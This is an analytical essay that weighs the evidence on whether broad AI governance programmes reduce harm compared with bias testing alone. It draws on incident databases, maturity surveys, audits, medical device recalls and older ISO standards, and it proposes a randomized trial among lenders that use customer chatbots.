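Testing, documenting and auditing cost the lender money, and its board could reasonably ask whether organisations that govern AI broadly cause less harm than those that only test for bias. No study appears to have answered this directly. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among 161 studies of industry practice, so the board has to rely on indirect evidence.

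Such evidence is more useful if it compares organisations or products, measures harm and concerns AI:

| Evidence | Makes a comparison? | Measures harm? | Concerns AI? | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' opinions of their own policies | No | No | Yes | Very weak |
| Maturity surveys | Yes | No | Yes | Very weak |
| Yearly totals of AI incidents | No | Partly | Yes | Very weak |
| Scorecards of public commitments | Yes | No | Yes | Weak |
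| Recalls of AI medical devices | Yes | Partly | Yes | Weak to moderate |
| Retests after a public audit | Yes | Yes, as error rates | Yes | Moderate, for bias only |
| Certified and uncertified firms under older standards | In some studies | In some studies | No | Moderate |

The AI evidence that comes closest covers only a small part of what a governance programme does.

### Organisations' own reports

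Stanford HAI reports that 25% of organisations in the AI Index and McKinsey survey credited their responsible AI policies with fewer incidents in 2025, up from 17% in 2024. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the policies. A company that had fewer incidents because it scrapped a faulty chatbot could still credit its policy.

The respondents were also judging their own work. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations, and its respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment. McKinsey advises companies on these subjects, so it has an interest in the findings too.

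The 25% is also hard to reconcile with how few organisations reported any AI incident. Only 8%, or about 40 of the 500, did so in 2025, the same share as in 2024. An organisation that had no incidents one year can't have fewer the next. Most of the 25% must have been thinking of earlier years, of events too small to count as incidents, or of incidents they believe they prevented.

### What a maturity score measures

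A maturity model grades how developed an organisation's practices are. In *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) built one for responsible AI and used it to survey executives at 1,000 large companies in February and March 2024. Each company received two scores out of 100. The organisational score covered practices such as policies, training and risk processes. The operational score covered what the company did to its systems, such as reducing bias or testing them against attack.

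Companies needed a score of 87.5 to reach the top level, "Optimized". Nine percent of companies reached it on the organisational score but only 0.8% on the operational score, and no company reached it on both. The average operational score was about 35, and 7% of companies scored zero.

Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies plan better than they execute. That is probably true, but the scoring exaggerates the difference. Organisational answers could earn 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, while an operational measure earned 100 points if it was fully in place and 0 otherwise. A company halfway through all its work could therefore score 50 for organisation and 0 for operations.

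A narrow programme can also get a higher operational score than a broad one, because the score includes only the risks that a company considers relevant. Suppose the survey lists two measures for each risk. A lender that considers only fairness relevant, and fully carries out both measures, scores 100. A lender that considers four risks relevant, and fully carries out six of the eight measures, scores 75, although it carries out three times as many measures as the first.

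Neither score includes the number of people harmed or shows whether any of the measures work. The answers came from executives describing their own companies, and four of the seven researchers worked for the consultancy Accenture. The survey is best read as a record of what large companies said they were doing in early 2024.

McKinsey's newer survey has a similar weakness. Organisations that gave responsibility for AI to a dedicated AI role, or to audit and ethics staff, averaged 2.6 on its four-level scale, while those with no clear owner averaged 1.8. But the score includes governance as one of its five dimensions, so appointing an owner may raise it even if nothing else changes.

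### Why incident totals cannot settle the matter

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. This 55% rise came while more organisations were adopting responsible AI policies. But people also used AI more and reported more of what went wrong, so the rise doesn't show that the policies failed. Recorded incidents per use would have fallen by 22% if use doubled over the year, but risen by about 20% if use grew by only 30%. The database doesn't record how much people use AI, so its totals can't show whether this rate rose or fell.

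The totals also vary by source. Human editors check each entry in the AI Incident Database, which leans towards English-language media and well-known cases. The OECD's monitor automatically collects news reports in many languages and counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that organisations define, classify and report incidents differently, which makes incidents hard to compare.

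Companies contribute very little to these records. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 incidents to the financial filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Most of the rest became known only because a journalist, researcher or victim spoke up. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), which analyses 480 incidents, therefore describes its sample as publicly visible failures, not a complete count.

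Comparing companies' incident counts can make the one with better monitoring look worse. Suppose two lenders each have 20 serious chatbot failures in a year. One reads a sample of chats every day and finds 12, while the other waits for complaints and hears of 2. The first lender appears to have six times as many failures.

### Scorecards of public commitments

Outsiders can check companies against their promises instead of relying on self-assessment. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including on security testing and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies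 scored zero on protecting their model weights.

Like the Foundation Model Transparency Index, this scorecard measures disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose this earns no points. A company can also earn points without doing anything. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that generate either. Two researchers scoring independently agreed on only about three-quarters of the indicators at first, largely because the commitments were vague.

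The seven companies that signed first averaged 69% on the scorecard, and the eight in the next group averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. They have no scores from before the signing, so they can't show that the commitments changed the companies' behaviour. The scorecard also doesn't measure whether companies with high scores harm fewer people.

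### Before and after a rule or an audit

Comparisons over time are more informative if some organisations faced a new rule and others didn't. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Unlike mines, which must count their injuries, AI companies usually don't have to count the harms their systems cause.

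In 2018 an outside audit found that face analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women between 21% and 35% of the time. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the three companies' new versions and found that the error rates had dropped to between 2% and 17%. They also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had left out, and found error rates of 31% and 23%.

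This is some of the best evidence that outside scrutiny improves AI systems, because the companies that the auditors hadn't named did much worse. But it covers only five companies, and those in the original audit may have tuned their software to that kind of test. The result also concerns bias, which auditors could express as one embarrassing number, so it doesn't show that a wider governance programme, with assigned owners, records and thresholds, would have worked as well.

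Medical devices provide some evidence on testing whether a system works. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 devices that the US regulator had cleared. Companies had recalled 60 of them. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled, after adjustment for factors such as medical specialty and type of manufacturer.

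A later study of 903 devices, many of them presumably also in the earlier study, makes this look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. But the gap shrank once they accounted for other differences, such as whether the product included hardware. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely.

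Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a careless company may never notice a fault and so never issue a recall. For the lender, this evidence modestly supports checking validity before release.

### What older management standards achieved

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to have followed certified companies for long. Researchers have had decades to study its older relatives.

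The most encouraging result concerns workplace safety. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official US injury data. Workplaces that sought certification to the OHSAS 18001 standard already had fewer injuries than similar workplaces, so a simple comparison would have overstated the standard's effect. The researchers therefore matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injuries changed over time. They estimate that certification cut cases of injury and illness by 20%. For example, if cases at uncertified workplaces fell from 100 to 90, cases at certified ones would fall from 100 to 72.

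Matching can't rule out every other explanation. A new director who cares about safety might seek a certificate and replace the dangerous machines in the same year, and the new machines could account for most of the improvement. Even so, this evidence is far better than any that exists for an AI standard.

Results for the other standards are weaker. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2008) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that those adopting the quality standard ISO 9001 grew faster and were much more likely to survive. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

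*Environmental management certification and environmental performance* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and Díaz de Junguitu González de Durana, 2020) examined 414 reports from Spanish organisations registered under EMAS, an EU environmental scheme similar to ISO 14001. Of about 6,700 indicators, 48% improved. The reports came only from registered organisations, so unregistered ones might have done even worse. *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance* (Erauskin-Tolosa, Zubeltzu-Jaka and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier findings in this field as "scattered and inconclusive".

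Two studies of the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 reached opposite results on share prices. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* reports that prices rose after 111 announcements, while *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) reports that they fell in an international sample. Neither result would show the lender whether certified companies suffer fewer break-ins, because share prices reflect how investors expect a certificate to affect profits.

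ISO/IEC 42001 shares its basic design with these standards, so it probably helps in some cases. But its effect is probably smaller than the 20% fall in injuries. An employer sees its injured workers, has to record many of the injuries and often pays for them. But a lender that wrongly refuses a creditworthy applicant never learns of its mistake, because the applicant goes elsewhere. In this respect AI harm is more like pollution, which also falls on outsiders, and the evidence that standards reduce pollution is weaker.

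### Paperwork or power

Sceptics argue that governance mainly produces documents. Ferron Vilchez (2016) notes that several critics have accused companies of adopting ISO 14001 symbolically, and Deng and colleagues describe similar worries that AI documentation is becoming a compliance exercise.

The filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied support the sceptics. Half of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor after the event. Only 1% led a company to revise its text to refer to the incident. The filings show that a risk statement can easily stay the same after an incident, though companies write filings for investors and may have learned more than they published.

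Governance also gives a system an owner, keeps records for tracing faults, and gives someone the power to stop a release. For example, a lender's credit committee could block a new version of a chatbot that produces false promises, even if that version had passed a bias test.

This reply is convincing only for programmes that have such a power, and few companies have shown that theirs do. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that trust and safety teams had enough resources or authority, and found it at only two of the 16 companies, Google and Inflection. New York City had an AI policy and weekly figures for its business chatbot, but neither led the city to take it offline.

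The lender can collect its own evidence by recording in its register of refused uses every release that its committee delayed, changed or refused, with an estimate of the harm avoided. A lack of entries wouldn't prove the sceptics right, because engineers who know the committee will look may fix faults early.

### A study that could decide between them

A better test would be a trial among lenders that use customer chatbots. Researchers would assign them at random to three groups:

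- **Bias testing:** the lender runs bias tests and does nothing else new.
- **Documents:** it also writes policies, risk assessments and model cards covering robustness, transparency and the other properties.
- **Documents and power:** it does all of this, and a named owner sets thresholds and can stop a release.

If the sceptics are right, the groups will end the year with similar error rates, but if the power to stop a release is what matters, only the last group's rate will fall.

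Outside testers should measure the outcome, so that it doesn't depend on what lenders report. They would hold 500 conversations with each chatbot before the trial and another 500 a year later, without knowing which group the lender was in, and count serious errors, such as false promises or disclosure of another customer's data. Upheld complaints could serve as a second measure, because test conversations don't show whether real customers were harmed.

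Choosing this outcome allows the trial to be much smaller. If researchers only asked whether each organisation had an incident, and 8% normally did, they would need about 4,100 organisations per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a fifth, to 6.4%. A survey of 500 organisations, split into two equal groups, could reliably detect only a fall to about 2.5% or lower.

Suppose the average chatbot makes serious errors in 5% of the test conversations, and lenders typically differ from that average by 3 percentage points. If each lender's results before and after are fairly closely related (a correlation of 0.7), about 80 lenders per group, or 240 in total, would give the same chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4%.

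A study would need more lenders if many of them bought chatbots from the same few suppliers. If one lender reported a fault, its supplier could then fix it for every customer, which would hide the benefit of governance. Researchers would so have to assign all of a supplier's customers to the same group.

The EU AI Act may allow a cheaper comparison between loan systems introduced shortly before its high-risk duties begin in December 2027 and those introduced afterwards. But companies can choose their launch dates, and those that rush to launch before the deadline may have the weakest systems. A regulator could avoid this problem by phasing in a new duty and choosing at random which lenders must comply first.
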